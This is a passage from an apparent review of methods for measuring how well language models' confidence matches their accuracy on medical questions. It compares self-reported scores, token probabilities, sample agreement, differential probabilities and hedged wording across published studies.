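|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
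| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. Calibration also varied by subject. The average ECE across models was 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

Part of each figure is noise, because 100 questions per specialty is a small sample. If a perfectly calibrated model always stated 90%, its measured accuracy would still differ from 90% by 2.4 points on average, and the gap would be larger if its answers fell into several bins. The study also reports no AUROC. A model that gave about 90% confidence to every answer would do well in this table, since all six were right about 85% to 91% of the time.

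### How the prompt and the scale change the number

GPT-4o's average confidence of 63% came from a prompt that made it divide 100 points among four options. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) instead asked GPT-4o and eight other models for a single confidence score. The scores were mostly above 80 and in multiples of 5, whether or not the answer was right. Unlike giving a single score, dividing points requires a model to consider the alternatives, but the prompt may not explain the whole difference because the two studies used different questions.

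Small details of wording can also affect the number. Boie and colleagues asked the models to "rate the uncertainty" of an answer on a scale where 100 meant "definitely certain". A model that relied more on the word "uncertainty" than on the scale would give a low number when its confidence was high.

A coarser scale doesn't necessarily make the scores more informative. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini all had an average confidence between 4.1 and 4.2, and their confidence barely correlated with how sure dermatologists were about the same case (correlations of 0.05 to 0.18). Scores on a scale from 0 to 100 can also be uninformative. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, a study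 of children's wrist X-rays, the older Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of images.

Researchers also have to convert confidence scales without percentages into probabilities before they can compute ECE. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a radiology test that uses a scale from 0 to 4 and allows "I don't know". A researcher would have to decide whether a 3 means 70% or 85%. The test doesn't need this conversion because it scores points directly. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero.

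The prompt must also make clear which outcome the probability refers to. In *Predictive accuracy of a general-purpose artificial intelligence model for cut-out*, ChatGPT predicted whether the screw in a repaired hip would break through the bone, giving both a yes-or-no answer and a probability that it would. The two often conflicted. Only 104 of the 377 "yes" answers came with a probability of at least 50%. The study also describes ChatGPT's confidence as inverted, because the median probability was 9% when it was right and 40% when it was wrong. But a "no" with a 9% probability of breakthrough expresses 91% confidence, so a sensible model would produce this pattern if most of the right answers were "no".

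### The probability of the answer token

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the model's confidence.

Suppose the researcher turns the man's message into a question with four options: A for appendicitis, B for a stomach infection, C for a kidney stone and D for something else. The model must reply with one letter. It assigns 72% to A, 12% to B, 4% to C and 2% to D. The other 10% goes to tokens that aren't options, such as "The". Dividing by the total for the four letters removes that 10%:

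$$p_A = \frac{P(A)}{P(A)+P(B)+P(C)+P(D)} = \frac{0.72}{0.90} = 0.80$$

Normalising over the options means rescaling the probabilities the model gives to the answer options so that they sum to one. It requires no extra text from the model, but the company that runs the model has to release the probabilities.

Bentegeac and colleagues compared token probabilities with self-reported confidence on 2,522 MedQA questions. They used the unnormalised probability of the answer letter because it is the simplest measure for users. The table shows six of the nine models.

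| Model | AUROC, self-reported confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 2-27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Token probability was better for all nine. Part of the advantage probably comes from its finer scale, because token probabilities rarely tie. When a model gives 95% to most answers, most pairs of right and wrong answers are tied, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5.

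The token probabilities were still too high, especially in the smaller models. Even for GPT-4o, the cut-off that best separated right from wrong answers was 100% after rounding. Answers above it were right 98% of the time and answers below it 66%, so an answer with a token probability of 99% fell in the less accurate group. Bentegeac and colleagues appear to have chosen the cut-offs on the same questions, which makes the separation look somewhat better than it would on new ones.

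A correction called temperature scaling can lower probabilities that are too high. It raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and normalises again:

$$p_k' = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With $T = 2$, the man's 80% becomes 55%. The researcher finds the best $T$ using questions with known answers. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), adjusting $T$ alone removed most of the calibration error of two overconfident open-weight models. This adjustment never changes which option has the highest probability, and it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

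### When token probabilities are missing or misleading

Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini because neither provided token probabilities at the time. A closed model runs on its company's computers, so users receive only what the company chooses to send. A company may withhold the probabilities, perhaps because they would help a competitor copy the model. Access can also be partial. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, requested token probabilities from GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 and received incomplete data.

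Reasoning before the answer causes a different problem, because the token probability then measures how well the answer letter fits the model's conclusion. If the model has just written "so this is appendicitis", the letter for appendicitis is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematics questions, found that overconfidence was particularly strong when the confidence estimate used only the answer's tokens.

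*Just how sure are you?* (2026) cites evidence that training on human preferences, which most chatbots undergo, can also make the probabilities less reliable.

P(True) is one way to use token probabilities without multiple-choice options. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives a prompt for it. The model sees the question and its own full answer, and judges whether the answer is true or false. Its confidence is the probability of the token for "true". The method also works for free text. For the man, the researcher would submit "appendicitis" as the proposed answer. But because the same model judges its own answer, it can repeat its original mistake.

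Another combines token probabilities with self-report. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, the model expresses its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, each standing for a range of ten percentage points. Instead of taking the digit it writes, the researchers average over all ten:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right)$$

If the model gives the digit 9 a 60% chance, and 8 and 6 a 20% chance each, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.87. The written digit alone would have given 0.95.

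Confidence can also be measured before the model answers. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) trains a model to choose between answering and asking for more information, and uses the probability of answering as its confidence. This improved the Brier score of three Qwen models and Kimi K2.6 on two sets of diagnostic cases. If the man left out where the pain began, a model trained this way should become more likely to ask, which would lower its confidence.

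### Agreement among repeated samples

The researcher can also send the same message several times with some randomness switched on. If the model keeps giving the same diagnosis, its confidence is high. For the man, ten runs might produce these replies:

| Reply | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| "Appendicitis" | 4 |
| "Acute appendicitis" | 2 |
| "An inflamed appendix" | 1 |
| "Gastroenteritis" | 2 |
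| "A kidney stone" | 1 |

The first three replies mean the same thing, so the researcher groups them, which gives appendicitis 7 out of 10, or a confidence of 70%. Counting exact wordings would give "appendicitis" a confidence of 40%.

Another model usually groups the replies. A common rule is to put two replies together if each implies the other. This can go wrong when one reply is more specific. "Viral gastroenteritis" implies "gastroenteritis", but not the reverse, so a strict rule would separate them even though a doctor might count both as correct.

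*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers spread across these groups:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$, and $H$ is zero if all the answers agree. With natural logarithms, the ten replies in the man's case have an entropy of 1.47 before grouping and 0.80 after, and the difference comes only from wording.

Entropy doesn't directly give the probability that the diagnosis is right. For questions with four options, *Calibrated?* (2026) converts it to a confidence of $1 - H/\log 4$. If the ten replies about the man had answered a four-option question, with seven for appendicitis, two for a stomach infection and one for a kidney stone, this formula would give 42%, while the leading answer's share is 70%. Both numbers fall as disagreement increases, but they can't both be calibrated.

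The main drawback is that ten samples take ten requests, plus the grouping. Even then the estimate is rough, because seven matching replies out of ten are compatible with a long-run share anywhere between about 40% and 89%.

### The medical evidence for sample agreement

An early comparison by Savage and colleagues (preprint 2024, journal 2025) favoured this method. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on free-text questions about diagnosis and treatment. The set contained 418 MedQA questions without their answer options, 200 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 105 new scenarios. At least two physicians marked each answer.

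The researchers asked each question 15 times and measured agreement in two ways. In the first, GPT-4 counted the replies that matched the most common one, which gave an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74 and fairly good calibration. In the second, they converted each reply to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. This gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79. But calibration was poor because nearly all the similarity scores fell between 0.8 and 1.0, so a score of 0.9 did not mean a 90% chance of being right.

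Sample agreement was not always the best method. Self-reported confidence was best for Llama 3 on diagnosis, and token probability was best for Llama 2 on treatment.

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, extended the comparison to ten open models, eleven specialties and six types of question. They used 1,810 exam questions, let the models write long answers that ended in an answer letter, and sampled ten answers to each question, reordering the options each time. Semantic entropy was the best method overall for both calibration and discrimination. Self-reported confidence improved with model size, while token probabilities averaged over the whole answer did poorly.

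The results varied by specialty and question type, and a single average would hide these differences. In pediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B (about 89% versus 85%) but less well calibrated. Questions about procedures were the hardest. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, was the most accurate on them, but its confidence scores were the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the confidence scores that best separated right from wrong answers, even though it was among the least accurate and least well calibrated.

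To reduce computation, Testoni and Calixto also tried to predict correctness from a single written-out chain of reasoning. They counted its tokens, its self-directed questions, and its uses of "Wait". A simple regression on these counts performed nearly as well as semantic entropy for two reasoning models. The regression needs questions with known answers to set its weights, and access to the reasoning, which may not be available for closed models.

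Sample agreement is a poor measure of confidence when a model makes the same mistake every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 100 questions written to provoke such mistakes. One describes a patient on blood thinners whose symptoms suggest a brain bleed, but who was born without a brain. The four best models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were right 48% to 52% of the time, compared with 66% for physicians. Over 15 runs, each model's answers were far more consistent than their accuracy justified. More samples would not help, because they would repeat the same mistake.

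### A probability for each diagnosis

The methods so far produce one number for one answer, but a patient or doctor also needs to know what else is plausible. The prompt can ask for a differential diagnosis with a probability for each condition. The model might put the man's probability of appendicitis at 70%, a stomach infection at 30%, a kidney stone at 15% and a muscle strain at 10%.

Suppose a model gives four conditions probabilities of 70%, 30%, 15% and 10%, which add up to 125%. If only one of the conditions can be the cause, the researcher can divide each number by 1.25 to get 56%, 24%, 12% and 8%. The rescaled list leaves no room for any other cause, so the prompt should include an entry for "something else". If a patient could have two of the conditions at once, the total can correctly exceed 100%, and rescaling would be wrong.

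Each condition that the model lists with a probability can count as a separate forecast. About one in five of the conditions listed at 20% should be correct. This method takes one longer reply and provides several data points per patient, but they are not independent, because usually only one listed condition can be right.

A condition the model leaves off the list gets no probability. This matters because Rao and colleagues found that models good at naming the final diagnosis often failed to give a fully correct differential.

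*Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* asked Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 for probabilities over four blistering diseases of the mouth. Their Brier scores for the leading diagnosis were nearly equal, at 0.104 and 0.109, but Claude's ECE was 0.251 and Gemini's was 0.083, most likely because Claude was underconfident. A model that is right 95% of the time but states about 70% confidence has a large calibration error but still a low Brier score, whereas a model overconfident by 25 points would usually have a much worse Brier score.

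Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to list up to five diagnoses, with probabilities, for each of 900 synthetic patients. The benchmark scores models on whether they flag a dangerous condition, and the company has published no calibration results for the probabilities.

Another approach samples several differentials and measures their entropy. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) groups the diagnoses from all the samples and interprets high entropy as disagreement. But if ten samples all list the same three diagnoses, each group holds a third of the entries, and the entropy is the maximum possible for three groups even though the samples agree perfectly. High entropy can therefore reflect a broad differential rather than an inconsistent one. Comparing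 whole lists, or only the leading diagnosis in each, would be better.

### Why the methods disagree

The man's message now has four confidence values for the same diagnosis.

| Method | Confidence in appendicitis | Cost | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported percentage | 90% | A few words or a second request | Which number the model writes after such an answer |
| Token probability, normalised | 80% | No extra text, but needs access | How likely the model is to write "A" next |
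| Agreement among ten samples | 70% | Ten requests and the grouping | How often separate runs reach the same diagnosis |
| Differential, rescaled | 56% | One longer reply | How the model divides 100% among listed conditions |

These numbers can be treated as estimates of the chance that the man has appendicitis only if a test on many patients shows that they match the outcomes, because none of them is that chance by definition.

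Token probability and agreement would be the same in the special case where the model replies with a letter at once and the temperature is 1, because repeated sampling then draws letters according to their probabilities. With enough samples, A would appear 80% of the time. Lowering the temperature applies the temperature scaling formula in the opposite direction, raising A's share to 91% at 0.7 and above 99.9% at 0.2. Agreement therefore depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

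In *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of Savage and colleagues. On published case reports with seven possible diagnoses, token probability had an AUROC of 0.760 and sample agreement only 0.584. Temperature may partly explain the difference. Sharma, Patel and colleagues ran small open models at a temperature of 0.2, where most samples probably agreed whether or not the answer was right. Savage and colleagues used 0.5 and 1.0, and saw no difference in discrimination between the two.

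The methods differ more when the model reasons before it answers. Suppose seven in ten runs conclude that the man has appendicitis. In each of those seven, the probability of the letter A may be 99%, because the model has already reached that conclusion in its reasoning. Sample agreement is 70%, which reflects uncertainty that the token probability in any single run would miss.

The studies also mean different things by "token probability". Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of a single letter, Savage and colleagues used the average or minimum over a written answer, and Testoni and Calixto averaged over long answers. Averaging can hide doubt about the diagnosis, because most of the words carry no information about it. If "appendicitis" has a probability of 60% in a ten-word reply and the other nine words have 99% each, the average is 95%. Bentegeac and colleagues saw a similar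 effect when they used the whole reply instead of the letter, which lowered the AUROC for Llama 3.1-70B from 0.84 to 0.77. Because the measures differ, their result doesn't contradict the two studies that favoured sample agreement, and no study has settled which method is better when each is at its best.

Self-reported confidence is loosely related to token probability. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), the two were positively correlated in 15 of 16 tests with Qwen2.5-14B. Self-reported confidence correlated more weakly with entropy, and often with the wrong sign.

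Combining the methods can help because they capture different things. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* compared self-reports, sample agreement and a hybrid that weights each answer's frequency by its stated confidence. The hybrid was the only measure that correlated significantly with accuracy for all four models, with an AUROC of 0.826 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.767 for GPT-5.

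### From multiple choice to free text

Most of these figures come from multiple-choice questions, but real patients don't come with a list of possible diagnoses. In the earlier exam example, leaving stomach infection off the list raised the correct confidence in appendicitis from 60% to 86%. The options also make the task easier. On a set of difficult published cases called DiagnosisArena, o1 was right 61.9% of the time with four options and 31.1% without them. If o1 were well calibrated with the options and its confidence stayed the same without them, it would then be overconfident by about 30 percentage points.

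Token probability is the hardest method to transfer to free text, where no single token stands for the diagnosis. The reply could begin with "This", "You" or "Appendicitis", and the probability of the diagnosis is divided among all the sentences that express it. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply gives the probability of that exact wording, which is tiny for a long reply even if the model assigns nearly all its probability to one diagnosis. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out that uncertainty measured on tokens can't distinguish a choice of words from real ambiguity.

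Sample agreement transfers better because it can group replies by meaning, but the grouping adds errors. Self-reports and differentials need no change. All four methods need someone to decide whether a free-text diagnosis is right. In the study by Savage and colleagues, two physicians agreed on 93% of answers, but the other 7% could matter when two methods differ by only a few points.

### Models from the second half of 2026

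Only one set of calibration results covers a recent general-purpose model, and it is limited to self-reported confidence on multiple-choice questions. In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho asked GPT-6 Sol to give a probability for every option on 1,373 MetaMedQA questions. With medium reasoning, its accuracy was 82.7%, its average confidence 97.3%, its ECE 0.146 and its AUROC 0.801. It gave at least 90% confidence to 93.2% of its answers, including 180 of its 237 errors.

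GPT-5.5's ECE on the same benchmark was only 0.062. The two studies used different prompts, so comparing them doesn't prove that the newer model is less well calibrated, but the results show that a recent release can still be badly overconfident.

GPT-6 Sol's confidence numbers were more useful for ranking its answers than as probabilities. The researchers compared it with Jev 1.13, a model that writes no text and returns a probability for each option. Jev was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.063, but both models were right about 94% of the time on the half of their answers with the highest confidence. Choosing a cut-off for GPT-6 Sol requires a set of questions with known answers, because a 90% threshold would accept almost all of its answers.

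GPT-6 Sol was 82.4% accurate on 915 DiagnosisArena cases, with an average confidence of 90.8% and an AUROC of 0.768. These cases are closer to real diagnosis than exam questions, but each still came with four answer options. The researchers ran each question once, so they could not measure sample agreement. For models released since July 2026, there appear to be no published medical results for sample agreement, and none for any of the four methods on free-text diagnosis.

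## Reading confidence from the words of an answer

Chatbots usually answer patients' questions about their symptoms in sentences rather than percentages. To score the confidence of such a reply, a researcher has to turn its wording into a number. The usual method is to find the hedges, ask people how much confidence each one conveys, and use those ratings to score new sentences.

### One reply, step by step

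Suppose the man with stomach pain gets this reply: "I'm not a doctor and can't diagnose you. This is probably appendicitis, though a stomach infection is possible. You should definitely go to an emergency department now."

The researcher first lists the phrases that express certainty or doubt and works out what each one refers to.

| Phrase | What it is about | Use in scoring the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
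| "I'm not a doctor and can't diagnose you" | The chatbot's role | None |
| "Probably" | Appendicitis | Confidence in the leading diagnosis |
| "Possible" | A stomach infection | Confidence in the alternative |
| "Definitely" | The advice | None |

Raters read "This is probably appendicitis" and judge how likely the chatbot's wording makes appendicitis sound, from 0 to 100. If five raters answer 55, 65, 70, 75 and 85, the average is 70, so the confidence is 0.70.

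Rating every reply by hand is slow, so researchers train a small model, called a mapper, to predict the average rating people would give a new sentence. For "Appendicitis is the most likely explanation", it might predict 74.

The number can then be treated like a percentage the model states itself. Appendicitis is the cause for 60 in 100 people who send this message, so a reply that conveys 70% overstates the probability by ten percentage points.

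The disclaimer can distort this calculation. If the chatbot opens every reply with "I'm not a doctor", the phrase carries no information about this diagnosis, but a rater who scores the whole reply may still give it a lower confidence score. A program that scores each sentence separately could make a larger error, because "can't diagnose you" looks like a refusal. If it scores the refusal as 0% and averages that with the 70% for appendicitis, the result is 35%.

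Researchers can check a confidence score by deleting the disclaimer from the answer and scoring it again. The score should stay the same unless the model adds disclaimers mainly when it is unsure. To test for that, they can compare how often the diagnosis is right in answers the model gave with a disclaimer and in those it gave without one.

### What an average rating hides

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) built a mapper of this kind on general-knowledge questions. They gave GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the correct answers to 200 questions and had them word each answer at five levels of confidence, the lowest being a refusal. Five paid raters then scored each of 10,000 sentences.

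The researchers used the most reliable raters to set an acceptable range for each level, one standard deviation either side of the average, and discarded every rating outside it. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings, about a quarter. If all the raters had resembled the reliable ones and their scores had followed a normal curve, about two thirds would have remained. The final test set contained the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings.

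On this set, the mapper's typical error was about 7 points, compared with 14 when the researchers asked GPT-5 to estimate the ratings. But the filter had removed the ratings that differed most. The 7-point error therefore measures how well the mapper predicts a consensus, and an individual patient could understand a sentence quite differently.

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that averaging hides differences between readers. They say that both 30% and 70% would be reasonable ratings for "I believe the answer is apple". Suppose half of all patients read "I believe it's appendicitis" as 30% and the other half as 70%. The average is 50%, so if half of such diagnoses are right, the ECE is zero even though every patient's reading is off by 20 points.

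Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) kept these differences in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. They asked 10 native speakers of each of seven languages for a lowest and highest plausible value instead of a single number. After excluding unreliable raters, they fitted a probability distribution to the ranges for each of 560 sentences. The average English range ran from 39% to 61%, so one reader's range for one sentence was about 22 points wide on average.

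Ratings also differed by language, with an average range of 47% to 69% in Italian and 34% to 60% in Japanese. GPT-5 mini wrote the sentences in each language, so part of the difference may come from its choice of words rather than from how people read them. Either way, an English mapper could give the wrong confidence for a translated reply.

### Ranking the hedges in radiology reports

Radiologists often hedge, and other doctors act on their wording. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) assigned probabilities to 2,066 uncertain findings in chest X-ray reports. Experts in earlier studies had disagreed too much when rating hedges directly, so Rabaey and colleagues asked only which of two sentences sounded more certain.

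Gemini first extracted the hedges about each finding, with an instruction to ignore doubt about anything else in the sentence. This produced 42 common phrases. The most frequent was "or" (as in "pneumonia or fluid"), which a simple list of hedging words could easily omit.

Four models (Gemini, GPT-4o, Claude and MedGemma) then each compared every pair of phrases ten times, using different example sentences, for a total of 34,440 comparisons. TrueSkill, an algorithm that ranks video game players by wins and losses, turned the results into a score $\mu$ for each phrase. "Most likely" scored highest and "less likely" lowest.

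Finally, two radiologists gave probabilities for example sentences containing these two phrases, which averaged 84% and 17%. The researchers fitted a curve through the two points:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.089(\mu-24.89)}}$$

A sentence with a score of 30 would get a probability of about 61%. Each uncertain finding got its own score from comparisons with the ranked phrases, so "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given the patient's history" could get different probabilities.

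Six clinicians checked the order of 50 pairs of phrases. On average, they agreed with the ranking 78% of the time, from 66% for one general practitioner to 86% for an internist. Their agreement supports the order of the phrases more than the probabilities assigned to them. TrueSkill scores depend on how consistently one phrase beats another, so two phrases could end up far apart if every judge hears a small difference between them. The study didn't check how often the findings were present. Its 61% estimates what the wording conveys, and the radiologist who used that wording may be right more or less often.

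### Whether hedges follow internal confidence

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was 80% sure, a researcher could learn what its uncertainty words mean and convert them to probabilities. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions.

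They measured internal confidence by agreement among repeated answers. If a model writes "This may be appendicitis" and 3 of 10 further replies contradict it, its confidence in that sentence is 70%. Averaging over all $S$ sentences that contain a hedge $E$ gives the hedge's usual meaning for that model:

$$\text{MIC}_E = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,:\,E \in s}\text{conf}(s)$$

Liu and Cohan calculated marker internal confidence (MIC) on one part of a question set and tested how well it predicted confidence on another part. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. When they used MIC to predict confidence on a different question set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only from 0.08 to 0.12.

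The shift could occur even if the models' rules stayed the same. For example, a model might use "probably" for anything from 50% to 90% on every kind of question. If most of those cases were near 85% on easy questions and near 60% on hard ones, the average would fall by about 25 points. Even so, a translation table built from trivia would give the wrong numbers for diagnoses in a clinical test.

The hedges were also close together in meaning. GPT-5's values varied by about 16% of their average, so if the average were 80%, most of its hedges would lie within about 13 points of it. Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the hedges, and for most models the ranking of hedges on one question set then correlated with the ranking on another at 0.68 or higher. Without "no hedge", the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For these two models,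 whether they hedged was more informative than which hedge they used.

Whether a model hedges depends on its instructions. Tao and colleagues asked models short factual questions with and without an instruction to hedge when unsure, then scored the answers with their mapper.

| Model | ECE, no instruction | ECE, told to hedge | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
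| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The questions were hard (GPT-5-mini got about 20% right), so these errors are much larger than on medical exams. The instruction helped every model except GPT-5, which hardly changed. The AUROC calculation treats a refusal as zero confidence, so part of the improvement may come from models declining questions they would have got wrong. A clinical test should therefore report refusals separately and include the instructions that the deployed chatbot gets.

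Terranova and colleagues compared hedges with the other ways of reading confidence in 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, hedges and self-reported percentages. Some hedged answers conveyed less than 25% confidence, which is too low because the most likely of four options must have at least a 25% chance of being correct.

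Token probabilities lost their advantage in a smaller test that used free-text answers instead of answer options. Their ECE was 0.54, compared with 0.49 for hedges. Both are very poor, but the lower error for hedges matters for free-text diagnosis.

### Choosing words for a known probability

A hedge can be wrong because the model misjudges its confidence or because it picks the wrong word. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested only the choice of words by giving nine models the probabilities. Each prompt contained 100 estimates of the chance of an event, such as a patient having cancer or a severe allergic reaction to a drug. The model had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how certain the estimate was.

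The study scores calibration by whether stronger phrases go with higher numbers, with a penalty for phrases the model never uses. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood and always chose the same phrase for the same input. On average, its use of each phrase was within 8 percentage points of the probability that experts attach to it. Qwen3-32B scored 0.78, and most of the smaller models scored much lower.

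On the second task, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. It matters to patients whether a 60% chance of appendicitis comes from thousands of similar cases or from a rough guess. But the test made the task look harder for the models than it was. Even the most scattered estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 points, so a model had good reason never to call them "completely uncertain", but it lost points for not using the phrase. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when its answers were scored against the variance of the estimates.

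A model that can put a known probability into words could first get a good number and then choose a hedge to match. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. They trained models to give each sentence a confidence score that matched the agreement among their repeated answers. Another model then rewrote the text with hedges that matched the scores, and could adapt the hedges to the reader. Human judges preferred the wording to that of the best alternative method 96% of the time on average.

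The training also rewarded correct answers and accurate confidence, but it mainly targeted consistency with the model's own answers. A model that makes the same mistake every time could therefore still sound sure of it. Rewriting in the second stage also risks changing how certain the text sounds.

### When rewriting turns "may" into "is"

Chatbots often simplify medical reports for patients. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the simplified versions keep the original degree of certainty. In one of their examples, a radiologist listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, but Qwen3-8B's paraphrase presented it as the cause.

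The researchers took 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge. Five models paraphrased each sentence or rewrote it in simple language for a patient. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without being told which was which.

| Model | Certainty changed in paraphrase | Certainty changed in simple version | Increases for every decrease (both tasks) |
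|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 25.8% | 12.5% | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.1% | 18.2% | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 38.3% | 26.0% | 0.6 |

When paraphrasing, four of the five models raised the certainty of sentences more often than they lowered it. The problem persisted in larger models. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the paraphrased sentences, and GPT-5.4 changed 19.0%, mostly upwards.

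Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase, and of 40% after five successive paraphrases. A report that passes through several models, for example one that summarises it and another that simplifies the summary, could come to sound more certain in the same way.

These rates depend on what counts as a change. When 129 people judged a sample of 240 pairs, mostly from science writing, they agreed with each other only weakly. GPT-5.4-mini matched their average better than a typical person did, but many of the changes it counted may be too small for most readers to notice. When the models rewrote whole findings sections, GPT-5.4-mini detected a change in only 2% to 5% of sentences, but Belem and colleagues haven't validated this version of the method against human judgments.

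Asking the model to preserve certainty helped only partly. The researchers tested such instructions on scientific findings, where distortion was more common. Combining all the instructions reduced the share of paraphrases with changed certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so the average change was close to zero. A test needs to compare each paraphrase with its source, because the average can hide these changes.

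The same comparison is useful when researchers use a model to shorten or tidy replies before scoring them. If tidying changes "This may be appendicitis" to "This is appendicitis", the mapper will overstate the tested model's confidence.

### What readers infer from an answer

The raters who train a mapper judge how sure a model sounds, which can differ from whether a patient believes it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much people believe a model's answers. They showed 301 people in the United States answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The questions were multiple-choice items from many subjects and short trivia questions.

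Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy and could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 or 0.60 for each of the three models. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out information that the probabilities contained.

Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them to cover all levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% right. Readers who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. This doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

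In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied in length. Readers responded to the wording as intended, but they also trusted longer explanations more. The extra length didn't help them spot errors, as their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence. Both figures are low partly because the experiment used each wording equally often whatever the model's real confidence. In a clinical test, two replies with the same hedge can convey different confidence because of their length, and a mapper that looks only at hedges would miss the difference.

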